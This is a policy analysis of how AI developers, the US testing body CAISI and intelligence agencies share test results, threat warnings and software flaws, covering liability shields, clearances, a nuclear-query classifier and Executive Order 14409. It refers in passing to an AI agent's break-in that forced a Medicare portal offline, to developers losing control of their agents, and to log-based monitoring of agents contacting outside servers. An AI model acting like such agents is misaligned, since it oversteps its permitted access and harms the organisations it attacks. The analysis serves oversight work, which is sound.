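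That last rule protects the report but not the underlying facts. Immunity goes further by sparing people punishment for what they report. American aviation combines the two. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days to a system run by NASA, the space agency, can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the Federal Aviation Administration learns of the mistake independently. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. The system gives pilots a good reason to report near misses that would otherwise stay unknown.

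Immunity is harder to defend once someone has been hurt. Under broad immunity, a developer whose agent had damaged a hospital's computers could escape punishment by reporting the attack before the hospital traced it. With a shield, an attorney general could still build a case from the hospital's own records. But investigators may use the report to work out which records to demand, so a cautious lawyer may still advise the developer to say nothing. Legislators could require prosecutors to show that their evidence came from an independent source, as they must when the US government compels a witness to testify under immunity, but this would make some justified cases very hard to bring.

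Most cyber reporting laws were written with victims in mind. A 2022 American law on attacks against critical infrastructure stops governments from basing enforcement on facts they learned solely from a company's report, unless the regulator accepts such reports in place of its own. The law still lets agencies use reports to prosecute offences arising from the incident, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, an unofficial legal site. A victim would welcome that, but a developer whose own agent has broken into someone else's server may be the suspect. The 2015 Act has a similar problem because it limits regulation only of "lawful" activities.

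According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill from November 2026, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. Nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings, and the board would have no power to regulate. This would keep learning from incidents separate from punishing those responsible, but other authorities would have to collect their own evidence.

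For AI, it would probably be most sensible to give developers immunity for near misses they report promptly, and only a shield for incidents that harm someone. The line between the two would be hard to draw. In the Medicare break-in, nobody was injured, but Services Australia had to take a portal offline, so it would be odd to call it a near miss.

### When sharing is worth it for the developer

A simple model shows why these protections affect what a voluntary body receives. The developer compares its expected benefit from sharing, *B*, with the chance that sharing leads to harm times the size of the loss, *L*. Harm can come from a leak, with probability *p*, or from adverse use by the government, with probability *q*. If both are small enough to ignore the chance of their happening together, the developer shares when

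*B* > (*p* + *q*) × *L*.

In an example with invented figures, the test report is worth $2 million to the developer, because CAISI may find problems that would be expensive to fix after release. Either kind of harm would cost $40 million.

| Protection | Chance of leak | Chance of adverse use | Expected loss | Does the developer share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% | $3.2 million | No |
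| Better security | 1% | 5% | $2.4 million | No |
| Purpose limitation | 3% | 1% | $1.6 million | Yes |
| Both | 1% | 1% | $0.8 million | Yes |

Purpose limitation is enough in this example because the developer fears adverse use more than a leak. It would not be enough for the weights of the developer's best model, because a promise about how officials will use the weights does not make a leak less likely. If a leak would cost $5 billion, even a 1% chance of one gives an expected loss of $50 million.

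The model fails for information that reveals wrongdoing. Suppose the test report shows that the developer knowingly broke the law. The developer would pay a reduced penalty of $30 million if it confessed, but only $10 million on average if it stayed silent, because it would have a 10% chance of being caught and paying $100 million. Better security doesn't change this incentive to stay silent, and a purpose limitation strong enough to change it would amount to a pardon. In the model, punishment is also only a loss to avoid, though the public may have good reason to want it.

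In this example, the developer would benefit from confessing only if its chance of being caught rose above 30%. Audits, log inspections and whistleblower protection can raise that chance, and a duty to report adds a penalty for not reporting. A body that relies on voluntary reports should therefore expect to hear least about deliberate misconduct, and shouldn't take a lack of reports as evidence that such misconduct is rare.

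### Passing the report on and giving it back

CAISI may have good reason to share parts of the test report. For example, the maker of the flawed software needs to know about the flaw, but not the prompts or the training method. Under an agreement with originator control, CAISI would have to ask the AI developer before sharing even a description of the flaw. This protects the developer but could delay an urgent warning, so the agreement should specify what happens if the developer doesn't answer.

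Reports of attacks on developers need particular care. Thurnherr warns that detailed reports could reveal a company's weaknesses to people who want to steal its models, and suggests that less detailed versions might be safer to share. California's SB 53 requires officials to consider trade secrets and security risks before passing reports on, but leaves the decision to them. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. It doesn't limit warnings the Commission must issue, or duties to provide information under criminal law.

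Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires European authorities to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. In the United States, federal law bars agencies from destroying official records except under rules that the National Archives has approved. CAISI could return a developer's original report after testing and still have to keep its own notes and any emails that quote the report. An agency may therefore be unable to lawfully keep a promise to destroy "all copies". The developer can avoid part of the problem by letting officials read the most sensitive pages on its own system.

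Agency staff can remember what they learned about a developer's models even after the agency deletes its files. An evaluator who has studied five companies' unreleased models is an attractive recruit for any of those companies. People also move from developers to agencies. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Bodies that test frontier models need people who have built them, so a ban on such moves would deprive these bodies of much of their expertise.

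American rules don't generally stop a former official from taking a job at a company, but they bar the official from representing it before the government on a specific matter the official worked on, such as the company's testing agreement. The Trade Secrets Act applies to someone "being" a federal employee, so it may not cover a person who has left. The general law against stealing trade secrets does cover former officials, but prosecutors would have to prove that an idea the official brought to a new employer came from a rival's test report. EU officials remain bound by secrecy after they leave. For two years they must also notify their institution of any new job, and the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. British civil servants may also need approval for outside jobs.

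When people move from a company to an agency, the main concern is favouritism. American officials cannot work on matters in which they have a financial interest, and normally stay out of matters involving their former employer for a year. At a small office, this may mean that the person who best understands a company's models can't test them. Restricting each evaluator to one or two developers would limit the information anyone could take to a rival, but would also make it harder to compare models.

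### Testing without handing over the secrets

The most secure option is for developers to keep their information and have evaluators work on their premises. The evaluators use the developer's computers and leave their notes behind, so the weights and logs stay in the building. However, they can't confirm on their own that they are testing the model the company will sell. The developer could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would change if anyone altered them, but the evaluators would still have to trust the developer to use the same weights after release. They also can't safely use classified questions on a machine that may record everything they type.

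A secure enclave can let an oversight body test a developer's model without showing the developer the test questions or giving the body a readable copy of the weights. The enclave is a locked area inside a processor that encrypts its data so that nothing else on the machine, including the owner's software, can read it. Before sending anything in, each side receives a signed statement from the chip identifying the program running there. If it is the program they agreed on, the developer sends encrypted weights and the oversight body sends encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results that both have approved.

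However, both sides have to trust the chip. In 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a cheap device attached to the memory to extract secret keys from several makers' supposedly secure processors. The attacker needs physical access, so each side has reason to worry if the machine is in the other's building. Even a perfect enclave shows only which model ran inside it, so evaluators can't tell whether the company uses the same model elsewhere. If they get only a final score, they also can't read a strange answer and follow it up.

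In March 2026 CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data its owner won't share. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study ways to evaluate AI systems when the data, models or test questions must stay confidential. They will use OpenMined's main program, PySyft, which lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*.

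In a typical use of PySyft, the evaluator writes an analysis using made-up data in the same format as the real data. The data's owner checks the code and runs it on the real data, and the evaluator receives the result. CAISI could use this method to find out how many times a developer's agents had tried to reach an outside server, without reading the logs themselves. NIST's announcement describes research aims but no results. Its examples of what to measure are effects on work and productivity, so CAISI may still have much to do before it can use the method to measure dangerous capabilities.

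The method also relies heavily on the developer to supply complete logs. If some are left out, the evaluator receives a wrong count and has no easy way to notice. An independent auditor could check the logs for gaps, but would then have to see the material the method is meant to keep private. And an evaluator who can't browse the logs can count only the kinds of misconduct they thought to look for. A search for attempts to copy the model's weights, for example, would not have found the Medicare break-in.

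## How intelligence reaches the oversight body and developers

An evaluator who can search a developer's logs still has to know what to search for, and some of the best leads are in intelligence agencies' files. The agencies can rarely share a file unchanged. They have to produce a version that an engineer without a clearance may read, and each change takes time or removes detail.

### What agencies know that developers don't

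Warnings of theft and infiltration are the most urgent intelligence. A developer can detect a strange login on its servers without being able to tell that a foreign intelligence service bought the password. The oversight body also needs these warnings to protect itself, since it may hold the secrets of several developers.

Developers often know more than agencies about how adversaries use their models, though they see accounts, not the people behind them. In distillation, for example, someone puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI) of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts could have passed for busy customers. An agency that had read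 the organisers' messages could tell Anthropic which resellers supplied the accounts and tell CAISI which abilities the organisers were trying to copy.

Testers also need weapons expertise to judge how dangerous a model's answer is. An oversight body can hire many of the right biology experts from universities, but nearly all nuclear weapons experts work for governments and may not discuss what they know.

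### From an intercept to a password reset

Suppose an allied country's intelligence agency overhears two hackers planning to copy a model's weights on Friday night, using the stolen login of an engineer at an American developer. The agency sends a report to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

Under originator control, the NSA needs the ally's permission before it can warn the company. The ally may agree within the hour, or it may refuse, in which case the company never learns about the intelligence. It might refuse to protect its access to the group's conversations, which took years to gain, when the weights at risk belong to someone else.

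If the ally agrees, an analyst rewrites the report to remove its sources and methods (who or what supplied the information, and how). The details most useful to the company are often the ones that reveal the source. If only two hackers knew which engineer's login they had, naming the engineer would show them that someone had overheard them. The analyst may instead write "an account with access to the weights", and the company then has to check hundreds of accounts.

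A vaguer report is also harder to believe. In *Sharing and Using Intelligence in International Organizations*, Boatner (2000) drew on 30 years of producing American intelligence and two years of helping to share it with the United Nations. She noted that UN weapons inspectors lost confidence in tips when searches found nothing and the suppliers wouldn't discuss their sources. Similarly, a developer that has twice shut down its servers because of false warnings may respond slowly to a third.

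The analyst puts the rewritten version at the bottom of the report, below a "tear line". An officer with a printed copy could tear the page there and hand over the lower part, which has a lower classification or none. The intercept itself stays top secret, unlike in downgrading, where an authorised official lowers the classification of the original information. Writing the tear line along with the report adds little delay. If CAISI has to request one later, it may wait days, and it can only ask if it knows the report exists.

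The table shows how the invented report might change.

| Version | What it says | Who may read it | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret original | Two named hackers have a named engineer's login and will use it on Friday night to copy the weights | Officials with a top secret clearance and a need to know | Very little, because they don't run the company's servers |
| Secret tear line | A hostile group has a login for an account with access to the weights and will use it soon | Developer's staff with a secret clearance and a need to know | Check every account with that access |
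| Unclassified version | Hostile groups are trying to steal AI companies' logins | Anyone | Remind staff to be careful |

A company can use the secret version of the intelligence only if someone on its staff has a clearance. That person may be the head of security, who can order a check of the accounts but can't tell the uncleared engineers why. Everyone at the company can read the unclassified version, but it contains little that a competent engineer didn't already know.

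The developer then has to act without exposing the source. If it disables one login an hour after the hackers discussed it, they may guess why. It could make every employee reset their password, which hides the reason but takes longer. Or it could search its logs for odd behaviour by the account and act on what it finds, so that its own monitoring explains the response. Meanwhile, the hackers may be stealing the model weights. The agency may want the theft to begin so that it can watch the group, whereas the developer will want to stop it at once. They should agree in advance who decides, because this would be hard to negotiate during an attack.

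### Clearances for people and companies

Applicants for an American security clearance need sponsorship from a government agency or a company that already does classified work, and the vetting can take months. They must normally be US citizens, which excludes many researchers at frontier developers, perhaps including the one who best understands the system under attack. Citizenship is also a crude test of trust. Boatner, writing about the staff of international organisations, concluded that neither nationality nor country of birth reliably shows who can safely see intelligence.

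A company needs a separate approval, called a facility clearance, before it can do classified work or keep classified documents. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, generally because it needs the company for classified work. The government examines whether foreign owners or lenders could influence the company, vets its senior managers and makes it appoint a security officer. The government must also approve the rooms and computers that will hold the documents. A developer with large foreign investors may have to put its classified work under managers whom those investors can't control.

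Some arrangements are quicker. A cleared employee of an uncleared company can read a report at a government office but not take it away. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors clearances for some people at infrastructure companies that have no classified contracts. In 2013 the FBI gave bank staff one-day clearances so it could brief them on attacks disrupting the banks' websites. Such briefings suit an emergency better than a long investigation, in which the company's staff would need to consult the documents again.

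Staff at oversight bodies also need clearances. CAISI leads unclassified work, so it relies on specialists from other agencies, through its TRAINS Taskforce, for much of the information its own staff can't see. The EU AI Office has a harder problem because EU officials must be vetted by their own country's security authority before they can handle information graded "confidential" or higher. The Office therefore depends on national governments to vet its staff as well as to supply the intelligence.

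### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

American law treats nuclear weapons information differently from everything else. The Atomic Energy Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, on producing material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on using that material to generate energy, except for what the government has declassified. An intercepted message becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, but the Act makes Restricted Data secret from the moment it exists, a rule lawyers call "born secret". Taken literally, the rule covers notes that a physicist writes at home without ever having seen a government document.

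In 1979 the government used the rule to persuade a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. Other publications then printed similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider the Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but warn that courts presume such bans on publication to be unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

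A language model can put a developer in that writer's position without anyone intending it. If an engineer at an uncleared company asks a model about bomb design and gets a confident, detailed answer, the engineer can't tell whether it is right. A government weapons designer could tell but isn't allowed to say, because confirming the answer would reveal Restricted Data to someone without a clearance, and even calling it wrong would help narrow down the truth.

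If the page is right, the company's logs and backups now contain what the Act appears to treat as Restricted Data. When classified information ends up on an ordinary computer, officials normally isolate the machine and erase the copies. That wouldn't be enough here, because the model could write the page again. Treating the weights as classified would go further, but the company could then no longer run its product on ordinary servers. Courts haven't ruled on whether a model's answer counts as Restricted Data, or on what its developer must do about it.

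A careful developer has good reason not to test its own model's knowledge of nuclear weapons too hard, even though someone should test it thoroughly. The practical solution is for people with security clearances to do the testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

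### A classifier for nuclear questions

After a year of these tests, NNSA and Anthropic started work on a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and concerning, much as a spam filter sorts email. NNSA knew which questions suggest that someone is trying to build a weapon, but it could not simply share that knowledge with Anthropic because much of it was classified. Anthropic knew how to build classifiers and had millions of real conversations, but it could not simply send them to NNSA because it had to protect its users' privacy.

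NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish weapons development from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to use it. The list was in effect a tear line, giving Anthropic's engineers the warning signs without the weapons physics behind them.

Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, the company used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless, so that NNSA never had to read a real user's conversation. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 artificial prompts. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier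 and repeated the process.

In this preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all queries correctly. All its errors were therefore missed weapons queries. Since it missed 5.2% of weapons queries but mislabeled only 3.8% of all queries, weapons queries must have made up about 73% of the test. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of those 80.

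Almost all real conversations are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate matters. If a million people ask about nuclear subjects and 100 of them want a weapon, the classifier, with the measured detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag about 95 of the 100. It would also flag about 10,000 students, patients and newspaper readers.

Anthropic saw false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who were posing as attackers and didn't know it was running. The results are encouraging, but the company's announcement gives no accuracy figure for real traffic, and the artificial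 prompts may have been easier to classify than questions from someone trying to hide their purpose.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called Anthropic's promise "security theater", arguing that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She is right that a model can't reproduce a document it never had access to. But the *Progressive* writer hadn't seen the secret documents either, and a model trained on most of the public literature could combine it in a similar way. Anthropic's announcement doesn't settle the matter, because it omits what NNSA's testers obtained from Claude.

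Another limit is that the classifier protects only the service Anthropic runs, so someone who stole the weights could use the model without it. An attacker who could tell which questions it flags might also work out some of the indicators, and so learn what worries NNSA. But NNSA could write the list of indicators once and let other developers use it, which is a big advantage over a threat warning. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers.

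The work was slow by the industry's standards. About 16 months passed between NNSA's first tests and the announcement in August 2025, and Anthropic released several newer models in that time. The classifier could still work with those models because it classifies conversations. A finding about one model's weaknesses would have become outdated much sooner.

### Threat warnings in 2026

In October 2024, President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* required agencies to make sure the AI industry could get relevant counterintelligence (information about foreign spying), according to Zafar's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*. The memorandum also required intelligence officials to get better at identifying foreign threats to AI companies and chip makers. The Energy Department had to test models for nuclear and radiological risks and recommend any action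 needed to prevent disclosure of Restricted Data.

In June 2026 President Trump replaced that memorandum with one that directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect frontier models from theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

The clearest current promise to warn developers covers only foreign campaigns to distill American models. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made it in a memo to agency heads on 23 April 2026. He accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo commits the administration to telling American AI companies about such campaigns, including "the tactics employed and actors involved",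 as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

Naming the actors would help the companies most, since they had already found many of the accounts themselves. But the memo is a statement of policy that a developer can't enforce. It also concerns people who copy a model by querying it, so it doesn't cover warning a company whose engineer is secretly working for a foreign government. The FBI leads in investigating spying inside the United States and would usually deliver such a warning, at its own discretion. American intelligence agencies have a formal duty to warn people whom someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap, but the duty doesn't cover the theft of model weights.

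Two more routes cover cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires agencies to have procedures for passing threat information to companies, including classified information to people with clearances. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 adds an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse led by the Treasury, with help from the NSA and the government's civilian cyber-defence agency. The Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches, in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and infrastructure operators. This suits flaws in software that thousands of organisations use, but is a poor fit for a warning about one person at one company. The order also lets officials share classified assessments of models' hacking abilities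 with developers "as appropriate", but it creates no rights enforceable in court.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026, would set up a confidential way for developers to report distillation to the government. Just Security presumes that information would also flow back to developers in practice. It would be safer to write that into the bill, because a company that reports an attack and hears nothing has less reason to report the next one.

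Developers could also warn each other, but they worry about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report that members of the Frontier Model Forum still shared little about distillation for this reason. The Just Security writer, whose organisation has asked the antitrust agencies for guidance, thinks that narrow exchanges about attackers would probably survive in court but that cautious company lawyers will hold them back anyway. Until the agencies issue guidance, an oversight body could help by collecting reports from each developer and sending all of them a warning that doesn't name the victim.

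### Favoured companies and a captured body

Whoever decides which companies to brief can help some of them and hurt others. A developer warned of an attack can fix its systems, while a rival that wasn't warned could have its model weights stolen. The clearance rules already favour companies that work for the government, because those companies have sponsors. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A newer developer without such a contract may be just as attractive to thieves but have nobody cleared to receive a warning.

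Access can also depend on politics. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a move O'Brien and Toropin (2026) called unprecedented in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. The Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, according to Salem (2026) in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. The dispute put the joint work on catching people who want to build a bomb in doubt, although it was unrelated to that work.

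Defenders of selective briefings can reply that threats can be specific to one company. If hackers have one company's login, telling five companies helps four of them very little and makes a leak more likely. Boatner advised intelligence services to assume that whatever they give an international organisation will soon be available to all its members, and a briefing for a whole industry carries a similar risk. This justifies telling only the target about a specific attack, but not withholding general knowledge, such as NNSA's indicators or a new method of creating fake accounts, from a developer that has fallen out with the Pentagon.

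Published rules would make favouritism easier to spot. A related problem arises in Executive Order 14409, which lets the government help choose "trusted partners" to receive powerful models early but sets no public criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what each organisation does. Agencies could take the same approach to warnings by briefing every developer that faces the threat, recording the reason for leaving any out, and letting an inspector with the right clearances read the record. Sending warnings through a civilian body such as CAISI might also help. In May 2026, two months after the Pentagon's declaration, CAISI announced that it had renegotiated its testing agreement with Anthropic, so the two kept working together despite the dispute.

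CAISI, a civilian body, may come to share the intelligence agencies' priorities if it hears about threats only from them. It would then tend to test for the dangers that worry them, such as Chinese theft, and might neglect those they rarely mention, such as a developer losing control of its own AI agents. It may also hesitate to criticise an agency that could stop briefing it. The agencies have interests of their own, since they are becoming large customers of the developers they warn.

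An oversight body can reduce this danger by treating intelligence as a reason to test a model, not as a substitute for testing it. If an agency claims that a model helps hackers attack water plants, CAISI can test the model on that task. It can also record which tips its tests confirmed and reserve part of its budget for dangers that no agency has raised. This works less well for tips about people, because testing a model won't show whether an engineer is a spy. For those tips, the body has to rely on the agency's word or ask someone with access to the source to check it.

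## What security and enforcement agencies may receive and do with it

Agencies that give tips to an oversight body usually want to know what its tests find. For example, CAISI might ask an unreleased model to break into a simulated hospital, and the model might succeed and also discover an unknown flaw in a remote-access program that real hospitals use.

The developer can treat this result as a safety warning and strengthen the model's safeguards before release. The program's maker can fix the flaw, and hospitals can check whether anyone has already exploited it. But an intelligence agency could use the flaw to read a foreign ministry's email and ask the model to find similar flaws. The defensive and offensive uses conflict because a fix would protect the foreign ministry as well as the hospitals.

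Secondary use means using information for a purpose other than the one for which its owner supplied it. The developer in this example agreed to a safety test. It would probably be glad for CAISI to use the results to warn the hospitals, but less happy for them to be used for espionage, especially if the foreign ministry is a customer. It also cannot see what an intelligence agency does on a classified network.

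### What Executive Order 14409 allows

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, starts by requiring the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, to develop a classified benchmark that tests a model's hacking ability. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting White House officials, CISA and the Pentagon.

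That phrase is ambiguous. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, think it means the director decides which models are covered, while Tom's Hardware interprets it as the NSA setting the threshold. Either way, an agency that spies on foreign communications makes the key decision. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role through the head of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

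The order also calls for a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model in development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", and can choose those partners with the government, partly to protect critical infrastructure. Earlier drafts reportedly set the window at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Agencies may see a model well over a month before it goes on sale, because the window comes before the release to partners.

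The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (the danger that an official steals or leaks the model), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirement on use matters most for secondary use, because it could stop the NSA from using a borrowed model against a foreign network. But the order lists no permitted or forbidden uses, and section 3 doesn't rule out espionage.

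The agencies that receive the models also have reasons to want them. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on faster military adoption of AI that directs these agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

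Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-approval of models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from Congress.

### What is known of the framework

An official said the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Companies at a White House meeting that week agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration did not publish it.

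Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excludes open models, so under the framework the government would not get early access to an open-weight model that matched Mythos, even though nobody could withdraw such a model after release.

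A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reports that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models cause before they are released. The Medicare break-in was roughly this kind of incident. Even the companies involved were relying largely on memory to know what the framework contains.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Later news has been about a separate voluntary accord between the White House and six companies. On 3 December they set dates for hiring external auditors and for board-level reviews, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). Those commitments cover the companies' own controls, not what agencies may do with a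 model.

Some critics think the government already has a de facto licensing system. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. In July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

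These events are well documented, but the companies' motives are not. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats Anthropic's case as an implicit threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that the voluntary programme is involuntary in practice. They may be right, but OpenAI's statement shows that the government made a request and does not explain why the company agreed. These events also happened before the framework was finished, so they are weak evidence of how it works now. They do show developers that officials who learn of a model's hacking ability may try to restrict its release.

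### TRAINS, the clearinghouse and a proposed coordinator

CAISI's predecessor set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) in November 2024. Its first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They contribute specialists and equipment, develop new tests and assess models together.

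In the hospital example, an NSA specialist might help design the test and be there when the model finds the flaw. This would make the test better, but the specialist would still know about the flaw after returning to the NSA. The government's announcements about TRAINS don't include a rule on what members may use in their own agencies' work. A rule could require members to report any flaw through CAISI and forbid them to use it until the software's maker had been told.

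The Treasury's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse could confirm that the hospital flaw is real, keep several teams from wasting time looking for it, and help distribute the fix. But the order doesn't require the clearinghouse to report every flaw to the software's maker. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse for fiscal 2027.

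*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for reporting "dual-use" AI capabilities, which could cause serious harm but may also help defenders. The system would cover cases where a clearinghouse for software patches would be little help, such as a model that turns out to be good at designing pathogens. A "finder", such as a developer or an independent researcher, would report the capability to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond, before the public learned of the capability.

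The proposal is based on a cyber-security practice in which researchers privately warn a software maker about a flaw and give it time to release a fix before they publish. For AI, defenders might use that time to patch hospital networks or prepare a medical countermeasure. Congress would choose the coordinator and strengthen the duty to report. Each type of danger would have a lead agency.

Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions could lead worried companies to swamp the coordinator with trivial reports, while others might stay silent because they weren't sure legal protections covered what they had to report.

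The label "defender" also doesn't solve the problem of secondary use, since the NSA both protects networks and breaks into them.

### How the government decides whether to keep a flaw

The United States already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying. Its 2017 charter covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. An agency that learns of one tells a secretariat at the NSA and recommends whether to disclose it. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and any agency with a stake in the flaw then has five business days to agree or object.

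If the agencies can't settle a disagreement, a board from about ten departments and agencies votes. Its members include the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the CIA and the Pentagon. An agency that disputes the result can appeal through the National Security Council. If the board chooses disclosure, the government normally tells the software's maker within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

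The board weighs the flaw's value to spies, soldiers and police against the harm it could do to people who use the software. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Britain's GCHQ has a similar process, made public in 2018, that also favours disclosure by default.

Keeping a software flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool it used to exploit the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations hadn't installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the stolen tool and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

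AI makes this process harder to run, because a board that considers flaws one by one can't keep up if a single model can find thousands. The US government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, according to a one-page report from the Director of National Intelligence's office, which left out how many the government kept secret.

AI also weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, because secrecy is useful only while nobody else finds them. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of them within a year. That rate should rise as more people get capable models. If one developer's model finds the hospital flaw in an afternoon, a rival's may well find it within months.

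The charter states that agreements with private partners may restrict what the government can disclose, so a nondisclosure clause meant to protect a developer's model could delay a warning about a flaw in another company's software. Agreements with developers should require whoever finds a flaw to tell the software's maker at once, which would also leave spies little time to exploit it.

Even a well-run process would cover only one part of the hospital result, the flaw in the remote-access program. The program's maker can patch it, but the model may still be able to find similar flaws in other software. Somebody has to decide separately what the NSA may learn about that ability and whether the agency may use the model.

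### Three ways to divide the work

The security agency could test the model itself. A civilian body could instead run the test and either share its findings for named purposes only or send just predefined types of warning. The table shows what the NSA would receive from the hospital test in each case.

| Design | Who runs the test | What the NSA receives |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by the security agency | NSA | The model, the full record of the test and the flaw |
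| Findings for named purposes | CAISI | The method and the flaw, for use only in defending networks |
| Defined warnings | CAISI | A notice that an unreleased model can break into hospitals through remote-access software, with the expected release date |

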